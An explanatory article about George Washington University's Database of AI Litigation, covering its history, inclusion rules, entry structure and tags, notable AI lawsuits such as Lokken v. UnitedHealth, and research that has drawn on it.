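# The Database of AI Litigation at George Washington University

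## What is the Database of AI Litigation, and why was it created?

The Database of AI Litigation (DAIL) is a free, searchable online catalogue of lawsuits over artificial intelligence (AI). Robert Brauneis, a professor of intellectual property law at George Washington University (GW) in Washington, D.C., runs it with the help of law students. GW Ethical Tech Initiative's *DAIL*, the project's front page, describes its subject as ongoing and completed litigation involving AI, including machine learning. The cases range from disputes over hiring algorithms to crashes of self-driving cars.

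DAIL follows cases "from complaint forward". A complaint is the document that opens a civil lawsuit and sets out the plaintiff's accusations against the defendant, which are as yet unproven. Legal research more often starts later, with the opinion, a judge's written explanation of a decision. Brauneis and the students add a case when they learn of it, whether or not a judge ever publishes a decision.

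Each case has its own entry. GW Ethical Tech Initiative's *Flores v. Stanford*, for instance, summarizes the case and its significance and cites or links to the docket (the court's running list of filings and orders), important documents and secondary sources. According to GW Today's *A Database from GW Law Informs Users on Litigation Relating to AI* (2023), the database is intended for lawyers, scholars and journalists, as well as people who might sue or be sued and want to research a specific question. Users can search by keyword, jurisdiction, area of application and other terms.

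### From complaint to judgment

U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that a federal civil case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, pays a fee and "serves" a copy on the defendant. According to U.S. Courts' description of the rules, the defendant then generally has 21 days to answer, though the federal government gets 60 or 90. Before answering, a defendant can move to dismiss, asking the judge to end the case early. The grounds might be that the court has no jurisdiction, or that the complaint describes no violation of law even if everything in it is true.

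If the judge does not dismiss the case, the two sides exchange evidence. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that the judge can grant when the important facts are not in real dispute. According to the Department of Justice, a case goes to trial if the parties have not settled and the judge has neither dismissed it nor granted summary judgment. The parties can settle at any point, and they usually don't need a reasoned decision to do so.

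According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases*, 355,243 federal civil cases ended in the year to 30 September 2025, and only 1,462 of them ended at trial. Northern Florida distorts the totals because it closed 148,428 cases, nearly all of them before the pretrial stage, so the last two columns of this table leave it out.

| How the case ended | All districts | Without Northern Florida | Share without Northern Florida |
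|---|---|---|---|
| No court action | 52,285 | 52,255 | 25.3% |
| Court action before the pretrial stage | 276,057 | 127,672 | 61.7% |
| Court action during or after pretrial | 25,439 | 25,435 | 12.3% |
| Trial | 1,462 | 1,453 | 0.7% |

About a quarter of these cases, shown in the top row, ended without any action by the court, typically about five months after filing. No judge had a ruling to explain, so a researcher who searches only opinions will miss them. The same search will probably miss some cases in the second row, because a judge can close a case with a short order that gives no reasons. The judiciary does not count such orders separately. These figures cover civil suits of many kinds, and AI suits may follow a different pattern.

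When a court does issue an opinion, it can come long after the filing. In the year to 30 June 2026, the median civil case took 6.9 months from filing to its end, but the median case that went to trial took 33.7 months to reach trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. In the 2025 figures, cases that ended by court action during or after pretrial took a median of 15.9 months. A ruling on a motion to dismiss can come much sooner. Neither set of figures gives the time to a first opinion, which would be the most relevant measure here.

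A court can publish an opinion in an AI case without examining the AI system. Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, studied 559 federal court opinions in which AI played a role in the dispute. They found that many such cases may be decided on threshold questions, such as whether the plaintiff has standing, meaning a concrete injury of the kind a court can hear, or whether a contract sends the dispute to a private arbitrator. Their clearest example is *Force v. Facebook*, in which the plaintiffs blamed Facebook's recommendation algorithm for promoting content linked to terrorist attacks. The appeals court held that Section 230, a statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post, barred the claims. The court did not decide whether the algorithm had caused harm.

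Yu and Hutson acknowledge that opinions reflect only the disputes that reach a judge and end in a written decision. They used opinions partly because the government's GovInfo site offers them free to the public, and because they judged alternatives such as PACER, the federal courts' paid system for dockets and filings, to be less accessible or less informative. These limits are a good part of why a free catalogue of complaints is useful.

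Starting from the complaint means that some entries will record accusations that later fail, and that someone has to return to each case as its docket grows. The database will miss disputes that settle before anyone sues or go straight to arbitration, whether or not it starts from complaints.

### Origins

Brauneis explained the reason for the project to GW Today in August 2023. He had looked "a couple of years ago" for a resource that tracked AI litigation from the filing of the complaint onward, and found none. He said litigation was moving so fast that someone who waited for a published decision "might be a year or two behind". The court figures make that estimate plausible for a case that both sides fight into the pretrial stage or beyond, but it is probably too long for a case that a judge ends on an early motion.

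The same article contrasted the database with the big commercial research services, LexisNexis and Westlaw, which it described as reporting opinions from finished cases. That description is slightly simplified, since judges also write opinions mid-case, but the database does have a different starting point. The gap Brauneis found has since narrowed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, for example, has helped build a tracker of technology lawsuits and regulatory actions.

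GW seems never to have announced an exact launch date, but its news reports place the database's creation between roughly November 2020 and November 2021, which fits Brauneis's later recollection. In November 2020, Mitchell (2020), in *Three GW Research Initiatives Awarded PIT-UN Funding*, reported that Brauneis and Dawn Nunziato, another GW law professor, had won money to form the Ethical Tech Initiative, a collaboration between law, engineering, computer science and media scholars. The plans included visiting technologists and a study of ways to combat disinformation, but Mitchell did not mention a database. A year later, Mitchell (2021), in *GW Initiative Supporting Equitable Access to Technology Expands*, wrote that researchers had created the database "in the past year".

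*GW Ethical Tech Initiative* (Brauneis, 2021), a grant record with a submission date of April 2021, links to the database's web page. Somebody could have added the link later, so it is only weak evidence that the database was online by that spring.

At the start, the researchers tracked cases to advance transparency, fairness and anti-discrimination in machine learning, Mitchell reported in 2021, and generative AI was not their main concern. A system that learns from past decisions can reproduce the discrimination in those decisions, and Brauneis wanted to use lawsuits to see where this was happening. He had already co-authored a paper on how little the public can learn about the predictive algorithms that states and cities use.

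Brauneis's favourite example in 2023 was bail. Courts use software to score how likely a defendant is to miss trial or commit another crime after release. Private contractors often build these tools and treat the details as trade secrets. A defendant can therefore be jailed before trial partly because of a score they cannot investigate. Brauneis told GW Today that such a person has "a real complaint".

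The project was originally called the AI Litigation Database, and the GW Ethical Tech Initiative still uses that name on its home page. *AI Litigation Database*, a post on the legal research blog beSpacific, reproduces the old front page, whose wording is almost the same as today's. At that time, GW displayed a static table of the contents as of 10 October 2022 alongside the live database, because some search engines had trouble indexing the live version.

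### People and money

DAIL is a joint project of the Ethical Tech Initiative and the GW Center for Law and Technology. Brauneis and Nunziato co-directed the initiative as of 2023. According to Dempsey (2026), in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, Brauneis and the privacy scholar Daniel Solove are faculty co-directors of the center, also called the Bernard Center. The front page also lists Brauneis as both a researcher and one of the people who built the database, so the project evidently relies heavily on him.

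Students do much of the work on the database. Brauneis teaches a course, "Law in the Algorithmic Society", whose students help update the database when they learn of relevant cases. The GW Ethical Tech Initiative credits Brauneis and 14 named law students with research and writing. It also credits five students, two of them among the 14, with setting up the database on Caspio, a commercial platform for building online databases. *GWU-Ethical Tech Initiative of DC* (Brauneis, 2023) lists student involvement "at all levels" and resources for the public among the initiative's objectives.

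Outsiders can also report missing cases through a contact form on the front page. GW says that it covers cases "as soon as we learn of them", but its front page and news articles don't describe a regular search of court records or a timetable for revisiting old entries. Which cases get in seems to depend a good deal on what Brauneis, the students and their correspondents happen to notice.

Funding has come from at least two sources. The Public Interest Technology University Network, a partnership of colleges and universities that funds work on technology for the public good, paid for the founding of the Ethical Tech Initiative in 2020 and renewed its support in 2021 with more than $135,000. That grant was for the whole initiative, which was also planning courses for people in prison and research on misinformation. GW did not say how much of it went to the database.

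The other supporter is TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society. Its academic members are the University of Maryland, GW, Morgan State University and Cornell University. The GW Ethical Tech Initiative says that the database rests on work TRAILS supports "in part", and that the National Science Foundation supports TRAILS under award 2229885. It again gives no amount for DAIL, and notes that the opinions in the database are the authors' own.

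### Size

Dated totals are scarce. The best official figure comes from Dempsey, who wrote on GW Law's website on 13 March 2026 that the database was tracking about 260 cases, of which about 40 (roughly 15%) concerned the use of copyrighted works to train generative AI models. The same article, *Shaping Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2026), ran in the winter issue of GW Law's magazine, so the count may be somewhat older than the website date.

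*Sue the Map*, an undated interactive globe that uses DAIL data but is not a GW product, shows a higher total of 293 cases. Neither GW nor the map's makers have explained the difference, and the figure is best treated as a lead to check rather than a second official count. GW appears to have published no total since the one in Dempsey's article.

Brauneis is a copyright scholar who holds that training generative AI models is not fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He told Dempsey that he expected the fair use question to be litigated over the next four or five years, and guessed that it would reach the Supreme Court. If he is right, future law students will still be updating some of those 40 or so entries.

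## Which lawsuits does it include, and how does it classify them?

DAIL's published rules take up one paragraph of its front page. There, the GW Ethical Tech Initiative lists what the database covers and one thing it leaves out:

- It includes ongoing and completed cases, whether or not a judge has published a decision.
- It covers AI in any setting, including credit decisions and criminal sentencing.
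- It includes "some cases" about statistical analysis or data protection that may not directly involve AI but are particularly relevant to AI projects.
- It includes disputes over whether an AI can be the author of a copyrighted work or the inventor of a patented invention.
- It leaves out litigation over patents that may involve AI or machine learning.

Completed cases in the database can be quite old. Barcott (2024) drew on the database for the guide *AI Lawsuits Worth Watching* and noted that the database held selected past cases that might influence current rulings.

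The rule on statistics and data protection leaves the most room for judgment, because the front page doesn't define AI or explain how relevant a data case has to be. *Dinerstein v. Google* was probably included under this rule. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025), a study of AI in health care, lists the case among DAIL's entries. A former patient objected to a Chicago hospital sharing medical records with Google for research on predicting patients' health, and the complaint was more about the records than about any prediction.

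### Three borderline cases

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, people with disabilities challenged an algorithm that the state used to allocate home care. Mansi and Riedl found the case in DAIL and described the algorithm as an AI tool, but it may not have used machine learning. A machine learning system works out its rules from data, but an algorithm can also be a fixed set of rules that people wrote. For instance, a program might add up points for a person's answers to a questionnaire and convert the total into hours of care.

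DAIL includes *Ledgerwood* anyway, either because its editors count fixed rules as AI or because they applied the rule on statistical analysis. Including it seems sensible for a database about automated decisions, since someone who loses home care because of a formula has much the same problem whether a person or a computer worked it out. But readers can't assume that every entry is a lawsuit over machine learning.

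Stephen Thaler's cases fit the rule on authors and inventors exactly. Thaler applied to register a copyright and listed his software as the author. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, the Copyright Office rejected the application in 2022, a federal district court upheld the rejection in 2023, and an appeals court agreed in 2025. The case ended in March 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. Thaler also filed two patent applications that named an AI system called DABUS as the only inventor, and the patent office refused both.

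According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, but did not decide whether the Constitution does too. It also did not consider Thaler's argument that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, since he had not properly raised it before the Copyright Office. A database that recorded only "AI cannot be an author" would omit these open questions.

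Both of Thaler's disputes meet DAIL's rules for inclusion, but GW's public descriptions of the database don't mention either one, so it is unconfirmed whether DAIL lists them.

An ordinary patent suit is easier to classify. In *Mullen Industries v. Meta*, which Yu and Hutson included in their study of court opinions, Mullen accused Meta of infringing patents on AI-enabled technologies. DAIL's rule excludes such a case because the dispute is about who may use an invention.

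The same rule excludes some cases that depend on the details of machine learning, even though DAIL can include a case about a benefits formula that may involve no machine learning. One excluded case is *Recentive v. Fox*, which concerned patents on using machine learning to schedule American football games and decide which television programs to show in which areas. Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, explains that the court held the inventions ineligible for patents because they applied conventional models to a new kind of data without improving the models.

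GW doesn't explain why it leaves out these patent suits. The reason may be workload, since so many products now use machine learning that patent suits could crowd out the disputes over harm and discrimination that first interested the project's researchers.

The rules also don't mention cases in which AI comes up only because someone used it in the legal process. Such cases account for 27% of the court opinions that Yu and Hutson classified by topic. It is unclear whether DAIL's editors treat them as "litigation involving artificial intelligence".

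### What an entry contains

The parts of an entry have stayed much the same since GW Law's older version of the page, and they work roughly as follows.

| Part of the entry | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Brief description | Lets a user judge whether the case is relevant before opening the full entry |
| Significance | Explains why the case matters |
| Facts | Give details that a user can search by, such as the jurisdiction and area of application |
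| Dockets | Let a user check how far the case has got |
| Documents | Lead to important papers from the case, such as a complaint or a ruling |
| Secondary sources | Lead to what other people have written about the case |

Dockets and complaints deserve more trust than the significance section because they are primary records that a user can check. The significance section is the judgment of whoever wrote it, usually a student or Brauneis, and it can go out of date when a court rules. Mansi and Riedl used the brief descriptions to screen cases and opened the legal documents when a description wasn't enough to decide, which is a good way to use the database.

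*LIA*, by Dhwanil25, describes an unofficial rebuild of the database that gives some clues to how its parts fit together. The software imports spreadsheets from DAIL's original platform into four linked tables, for cases, dockets, documents and secondary sources. A record number ties each docket, document or article to its case, so one case can have several of each. This matches GW's reference to a case's "docket(s)". A lawsuit often gets a new docket when it moves to an appeals court, and this structure lets the editors keep both under one entry. The rebuild also sorts cases by status, although GW's own labels may differ.

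*Flores v. Stanford* shows why the written parts matter. In this federal class action (a suit on behalf of a whole group), people in New York serving life sentences for crimes they committed as minors sued members of the state's parole board, including its chair, Tina Stanford. They argued that the board had denied them a meaningful chance of release. The board consulted COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The company that sells COMPAS treats the program's workings as a trade secret.

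A lawyer could not tell from the case's name that it involves AI, and a summary of the main claim might not help, because the claim is about parole. The brief description therefore has to mention both the parole board and the software. The problem of secrecy, which also worried Brauneis about bail scores, fits best in the significance section. A user should be able to find the record of the federal court in New York under "Dockets", and the complaint and main rulings under "Documents". Secondary sources might cover the parole dispute, COMPAS or both.

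GW Law's page for another case, *Sevatec, Inc. v. Ayyar*, has the same layout, and its title is no more helpful to someone looking for AI cases.

### Application tags

DAIL groups cases by subject mainly through application tags. Mansi and Riedl counted 48 tags in 2025 and reported that every entry had at least one. They searched nine of them: Biometrics Data, Disabilities Benefits, DNA Analysis, Fraud, Generative AI, Health, Agentic AI, Privacy and Public Benefits.

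A single case can easily fit several of these tags, which include areas of life ("Health"), types of technology ("Generative AI"), and legal and ethical concerns ("Privacy"). Some tags also overlap by design, since disability benefits are often public benefits.

The editors can give a case more than one tag, so the tag totals can add up to more than the number of cases. Suppose the database held only three cases. The first is about a chatbot that leaked medical records and has the tags Generative AI, Health, and Privacy. The second is about a cut to a disabled person's state benefits and has the tags Disabilities Benefits and Public Benefits. The third is about DNA evidence and has only the tag DNA Analysis. Each of the six tags has a total of one, so the totals add up to six.

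The tag totals add up to the number of cases multiplied by the average number of tags per case. If a database of 260 cases averaged two tags per case, its totals would add up to 520. Likewise, the percentages of cases with each tag can add up to far more than 100%.

Each total is still useful on its own. A user who wants to know how many cases are tagged Health can simply count them. Someone who wants the number tagged Health *or* Privacy has to add the two totals and then subtract the cases that have both tags:

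cases with either tag = Health cases + Privacy cases − cases with both tags

Yu and Hutson instead sorted opinions into seven topics of legal dispute. Intellectual property was the largest, at 29%, and consumer protection was third, at 18%. The seven shares add up to 100%, which suggests that they gave each opinion a single main topic. This makes the shares easier to chart but hides some overlap. For example, a suit over a hiring algorithm might be classified under discrimination, and a reader looking for all the employment cases would need a separate label to find it. DAIL's tags are better suited to finding cases than to charting each topic's share.

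GW's front page doesn't define the tags, so students might tag similar cases differently. Newer tags, such as Agentic AI, may also be missing from older entries that would qualify. It is therefore safer to try several related tags, as Mansi and Riedl did, and to search by keyword as well.

### The main kinds of case

In 2024, Barcott sorted AI lawsuits into copyright suits and suits over harmful outcomes. The second group has since become more varied. DAIL covers suits against both the developers of AI models and the organizations that use them. Ryan, Baptista and Lee (2026) observe in *AI Litigation Roundup* that early suits mostly targeted developers, while the current wave increasingly targets organizations that use the models.

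The table gives an example of each main kind of case. "Yes" means GW's page or Mansi and Riedl's study confirms the entry. "Probably" means someone who used the database described the case or included it in an analysis. "Unconfirmed" means the case appears in Barcott's guide, which combined DAIL with CourtListener, a free archive of court documents, without marking which source each case came from.

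| Kind of case | Example | Does DAIL list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | *Mobley v. Workday* | Unconfirmed |
| Credit | *Williams v. Wells Fargo* | Unconfirmed |
| Criminal justice | *Flores v. Stanford* | Yes |
| Facial recognition | *Williams v. City of Detroit* | Unconfirmed |
| Public benefits | *K.W. v. Armstrong* | Yes |
| Health insurance | *Barrows v. Humana* | Yes |
| Vehicle accidents | A self-driving car's collision with a motorcycle | Probably |
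| Generative AI and copyright | *New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI* | Probably |
| Harm linked to chatbots | *Raine v. OpenAI* | Probably |

**Hiring and credit.** Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, accuses Workday of selling screening software that discriminates against job applicants by race, age and disability. As Barcott points out, the case raises the question of whether the software's maker, the employer using it, or both are liable when it discriminates. The judge has conditionally allowed applicants with similar age claims to join together, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Workday failed in June 2026 to have claims under California law thrown out. In July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, and the case is still going.

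*Williams v. Wells Fargo* combines six class actions over home loans. The plaintiffs allege that the bank's automated underwriting system, CORE, was racially biased and that bank staff did not supervise it enough. The suit was still pending when Barcott wrote in July 2024.

**Policing.** In *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a Black man sued after police arrested him based on a facial recognition result. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the suit alleged that a detective had misled the magistrate who issued the warrant by omitting important facts, and that the city had no policy on police use of the technology. The parties settled in 2024, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit* marks the case as ongoing, perhaps because the court can still enforce the settlement.

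**Benefits and insurance.** *K.W. v. Armstrong*, like *Ledgerwood*, challenges a state's use of an algorithm to set benefits for disabled people. Mansi and Riedl found two more such cases in DAIL, *Michael T. v. Bowling* and *C.S. v. Saiki*. They report that judges ordered states to stop using such systems and return to their earlier methods, and that this often happened faster than in suits against private companies.

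The private companies in the study were mostly health insurers. In *Barrows v. Humana*, elderly patients accuse Humana of relying on an AI prediction of their recovery time to refuse care that their doctors thought necessary. DAIL also lists similar disputes with UnitedHealth and Cigna.

**Vehicle accidents.** The evidence for this category is limited. A user of the Electric Bike Review forum reported that DAIL listed one case about a self-driving car that hit and injured a motorcyclist and three about crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The post appears to date from the database's early days and doesn't name the cases, so their current status is hard to establish.

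**Generative AI and copyright.** The *New York Times* accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of copying millions of its articles to build products that compete with it. The newspaper supported its complaint with hundreds of examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles word for word. OpenAI responds that training is fair use and that such copying is a "rare bug". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) listed the suit in late August 2026 without noting a settlement.

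**Harm linked to chatbots.** In 2026, the website The AI Beacon posted an anonymous analysis of 49 OpenAI cases that cited DAIL as its data source. The analysis named four California suits, *Raine*, *Shamblin*, *Lacey* and *DeCruise*, in which the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is a defective product whose outputs contributed to deaths or other serious harm. It found that 44 of the 49 cases were still active in about April 2026 but did not give the status of these four.

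In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted 13 new complaints against the company in one week of October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who coordinated their suits and shared long identical passages but filed separately. DAIL's published rules don't specify whether suits like these should get one entry or eight.

### Lawsuits outside the United States

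DAIL probably includes some foreign lawsuits. An anonymous post on The AI Beacon counted ten among its 49 OpenAI cases: three in Canada, two each in Germany and South Korea, and one each in Brazil, India and Poland. The post is weak evidence, but GW's rules don't limit the database to American courts.

The database's foreign coverage is probably incomplete. Nearly all the cases that GW and outside users mention are American, and the editors have to hear of a case before they can add it. A dispute over a benefits algorithm in a Polish local court probably doesn't make international news the way a copyright suit against OpenAI in Munich does.

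## Who uses it, and what have they found?

The most detailed published use of DAIL is a 2025 study of AI in health care by Mansi and Riedl, two researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They looked at lawsuits and reported harms to see how patients get hurt. Most of the disputes they found were with insurers or state agencies, and none involved a claim against a doctor for a decision made with AI. Research on medical AI, by contrast, often assumes that the software makes a recommendation to a doctor, who decides what to do with it and may be liable if the patient comes to harm.

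### How they chose their cases

Mansi and Riedl took lawsuits from DAIL and from the Health Litigation Tracker, which Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute runs. Because some serious harms never lead to a lawsuit, they also searched AIAAIC, a public-interest repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation.

An entry qualified if it came from the United States, it affected or could have affected a patient's care, and the harm involved a task that doctors normally perform. Mansi screened the entries by hand in February 2025.

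| Database | Entries at the start | How Mansi screened them | Entries kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIL | 171, found with nine application tags | Brief descriptions, then legal documents if needed | 9 |
| Health Litigation Tracker | 195, from 2017–2024 | Summaries of each case's importance and potential impact | 3 |
| AIAAIC | 2,207, from 2016–2024 | Titles, which left 93, then summaries | 19 |
| Total | | | 31 |

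Only about 5% of the DAIL entries qualified, because Mansi deliberately searched widely and tags such as Privacy and Fraud also cover many cases outside medicine.

### Why 31 entries are not 31 events

According to the study's full list, the three Georgetown entries are *Barrows v. Humana*, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* and *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. All three are also among the nine DAIL entries, so the 12 litigation entries cover nine lawsuits.

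The paper's main text names *Humana v. Kennedy* as a Georgetown entry where the list has *Barrows*. The list is probably right, because the paper describes a dispute over Humana's refusal to pay for elderly patients' care, and Humana would normally be the party suing in a case called *Humana v. Kennedy*.

Some of the AIAAIC entries overlap with the lawsuits too. One describes the suit against Humana and another the suit against UnitedHealth. Two more cover an investigation into the program at issue in the UnitedHealth case and a Cigna system for rejecting claims in bulk, which is behind the Cigna suits. A rough count of separate disputes is therefore:

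31 entries − 3 repeated lawsuits − 4 reports on the same disputes = 24

The total depends on what counts as separate. *Kisting-Leung* and *Van Pelt v. Cigna* are different lawsuits, but both are about Cigna's automated denials. Mansi and Riedl acknowledge the overlap but kept the duplicates because each database might describe different aspects of a harm. That is reasonable in a study of the kinds of harm patients suffer, but the 31 entries would be a poor basis for estimating how often harm happens, since seven of them concern a single program, nH Predict.

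### Insurers and state agencies

Mansi and Riedl sorted the entries by the medical task that the AI affected. Of the 12 litigation entries, 11 concerned clinical decision-making, which includes choosing treatments and tests. The other was *Dinerstein v. Google*, which they classed as preventive care because the project aimed to keep patients from having to return to the hospital.

In all 11 entries, someone other than a doctor was using the tool. Some entries are duplicates, so the 11 cover eight lawsuits, four over state agencies' decisions about disability services and four against health insurers.

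Mansi and Riedl treat a state's formula for home care as clinical decision-making. They argue that a patient who can't get funding for care often can't get the care, so the formula effectively overrules the doctor who recommended it. Someone else might reasonably class these cases as benefits disputes, which would lower the figure of 11 out of 12. The finding that insurers and agencies were the ones using the tools would not change.

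The lack of claims against doctors is weaker evidence. Nine lawsuits is a small sample, and a patient suing for malpractice may not know that the doctor used AI. Mansi and Riedl chose their cases to illustrate the range of problems on the public record, and they caution that the cases are neither exhaustive nor representative.

The AIAAIC entries add some examples of tools that doctors did use. One is a program from Epic, a large medical records company, for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed about 63% of cases. Mansi and Riedl also found five entries about tools for doctors outside clinical decision-making, and report that most were withdrawn after complaints of poor performance. They contrast this with the tools of insurers and agencies, which patients had to challenge in court.

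This contrast is plausible, because doctors can refuse to use a bad tool and patients can't make their insurer do the same. But a database of lawsuits covers people who sued, so it can't show that suing was their only option. Many patients can appeal to the insurer first. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

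Mansi and Riedl want the law to spread responsibility for harm among everyone who shapes a patient's care, including insurers and software developers. They also suggest banning AI tools from medical insurance decisions. The lawsuits offer limited support for a ban, because several of the insurance cases were still pending and the main accusations were unproven. In their summary of *Barrows*, Mansi and Riedl present as fact the accusation that Humana used AI to "improperly deny medical claims".

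### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

*Lokken*, which is in all three databases, is a good example of what this kind of insurance suit alleges. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Lokken's family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

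His estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. The plaintiffs allege that the companies used nH Predict to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. nH Predict compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need.

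The best-known figure from the case is nH Predict's supposed "90% error rate". Potter explains that the plaintiffs based it on the share of appeals that succeeded, which was about 90%, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other 9,980 denials could be well below 90%.

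The figure has also changed in the retelling. According to the summary of one AIAAIC entry in Mansi and Riedl's list, the plaintiffs accused the program of unfairly denying claims 90% of the time, which is a different accusation. A DAIL user can avoid such errors by opening the complaint.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the lawsuit's state-law claims because federal law overrode them. He allowed two claims to go ahead, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. UnitedHealth's plan documents said clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. The plaintiffs can win if they show the company broke this promise by letting the software decide, so the case may never settle how accurate nH Predict is.

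A spokesperson for Optum, another UnitedHealth company, said the tool is not used to make coverage decisions, Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth has made the same argument in court, and the judges have left the question for later in the case.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth must also name the members of its internal AI review board. It does not have to disclose the program's source code, its data, or the rules and medical guidelines the program relies on.

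The court ordered the disclosure of some records going back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, so that the plaintiffs could see what changed. It cited a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests that they contributed to the increase, but the company might have changed other policies at the same time.

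The case was still pending in late September 2026, and the court had not decided whether it could proceed as a class action. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

Those dates may have changed. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs an extra month to disclose their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court issued another scheduling order on 18 September.

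On 1 September the court also let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint to add a "filed-rate" defence, the argument that a court can't award damages by second-guessing prices on file with a regulator. In the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs say that one measure of their losses is how much they overpaid for their insurance, given the company's alleged misconduct. They objected that UnitedHealth could have raised the defence months earlier.

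Georgetown Law lists 49 major filings in *Lokken*, 30 of them from after February 2025, when Mansi searched the databases. The case is still "ongoing", as the study labels it, but most of the dispute over evidence took place after the search. Anyone using the study to learn about a particular lawsuit would need to check the current docket as well.

### Advice for designers of AI explanations

In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) recommend DAIL to designers of explainable AI, which tries to make a system's reasoning understandable to humans. They argue that a good explanation should also help people act, for instance by contesting a decision, and that designers therefore need to know what matters in a legal dispute.

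They distinguish two kinds of useful information. "Legally informative" information describes the law, such as a doctor's liability for a decision made with a hospital's own AI system. "Legally actionable" information can serve as evidence but doesn't describe the law. For example, a patient's lawyer can use a doctor's notes in a malpractice suit.

Mansi and colleagues suggest that researchers, developers and lawyers study lawsuits together to find out which information matters, starting with databases such as DAIL and Georgetown's tracker. In *Lokken*, for example, the plaintiffs needed a court order, more than two years after they sued, to get documents on whether nH Predict's developers meant it to replace doctors' judgment. A designer who read the docket would learn that patients' lawyers want to know what role the software played in a decision, as well as how it reached its estimate.

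The paper also recommends AIAAIC, because lawsuits take time and some harms never lead to one. Epic, for example, withdrew a sepsis tool that had disrupted patient care, though no lawsuit forced it to.

The paper is a proposal for a workshop and doesn't test whether reading lawsuits leads to better explanations. Mansi and Riedl's health care study cites it and carries out part of the plan. Since the two works share two authors, they are better evidence of one research group's interest in DAIL than of wide use among scholars.

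### Other users

The other known uses of DAIL are mostly small: Barcott's guide, the anonymous count of OpenAI cases, the bike forum post about vehicle crashes, the interactive globe and the unofficial rebuild. beSpacific featured the database but reported no findings from it, and Dempsey wrote for GW Law itself.

There is also little evidence that DAIL is used in policy work. *AI Regulation Report* (Chelle and Ahmad, 2026), written at the University of Florida, analyzes major AI lawsuits by legal topic and by state. DAIL would be an obvious starting point for this analysis, but Chelle and Ahmad don't mention it and refer only to their own "compiled case set".

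According to GW Today, the database was created to help journalists, among others. No known news article, law review article or court filing names DAIL as a source, though a thorough search of news and legal archives might well find some that do.

Even that search would probably miss a lot of use, because a lawyer who finds a case through DAIL will normally cite the case itself, and a reporter is likely to link to the complaint.

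The project's old name can also mislead anyone looking for citations. Armilla, a company that assesses and insures AI systems, has its own "AI Litigation Database", which it describes in *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025). A reference to a database of that name could mean either one unless it also mentions GW or Brauneis.

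## How well do its numbers measure AI's legal effects?

DAIL's total is the number of lawsuits its editors have found. It does not measure how often AI harms people, how often those people sue, or how often they win, and any one of these can change while the others stay the same.

### Harms, lawsuits, entries and wins

A rough formula connects DAIL's total to the harm that AI does:

DAIL entries = harms × lawsuits per harm × share of lawsuits that DAIL finds

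Suppose AI systems harm 1,000 people in a year, 2% of them sue, and the editors hear about half of the 20 lawsuits. DAIL gains ten entries. The next year, just as many people are harmed and sue, but newspapers take more interest and the editors hear about 80% of the lawsuits. DAIL gains 16 entries, 60% more than the year before. These numbers are made up because nobody has a full count of AI harms. The example is also too simple, because some plaintiffs allege harms that didn't happen, and some suits, such as Stephen Thaler's over AI authorship, aren't about an injury of this kind.

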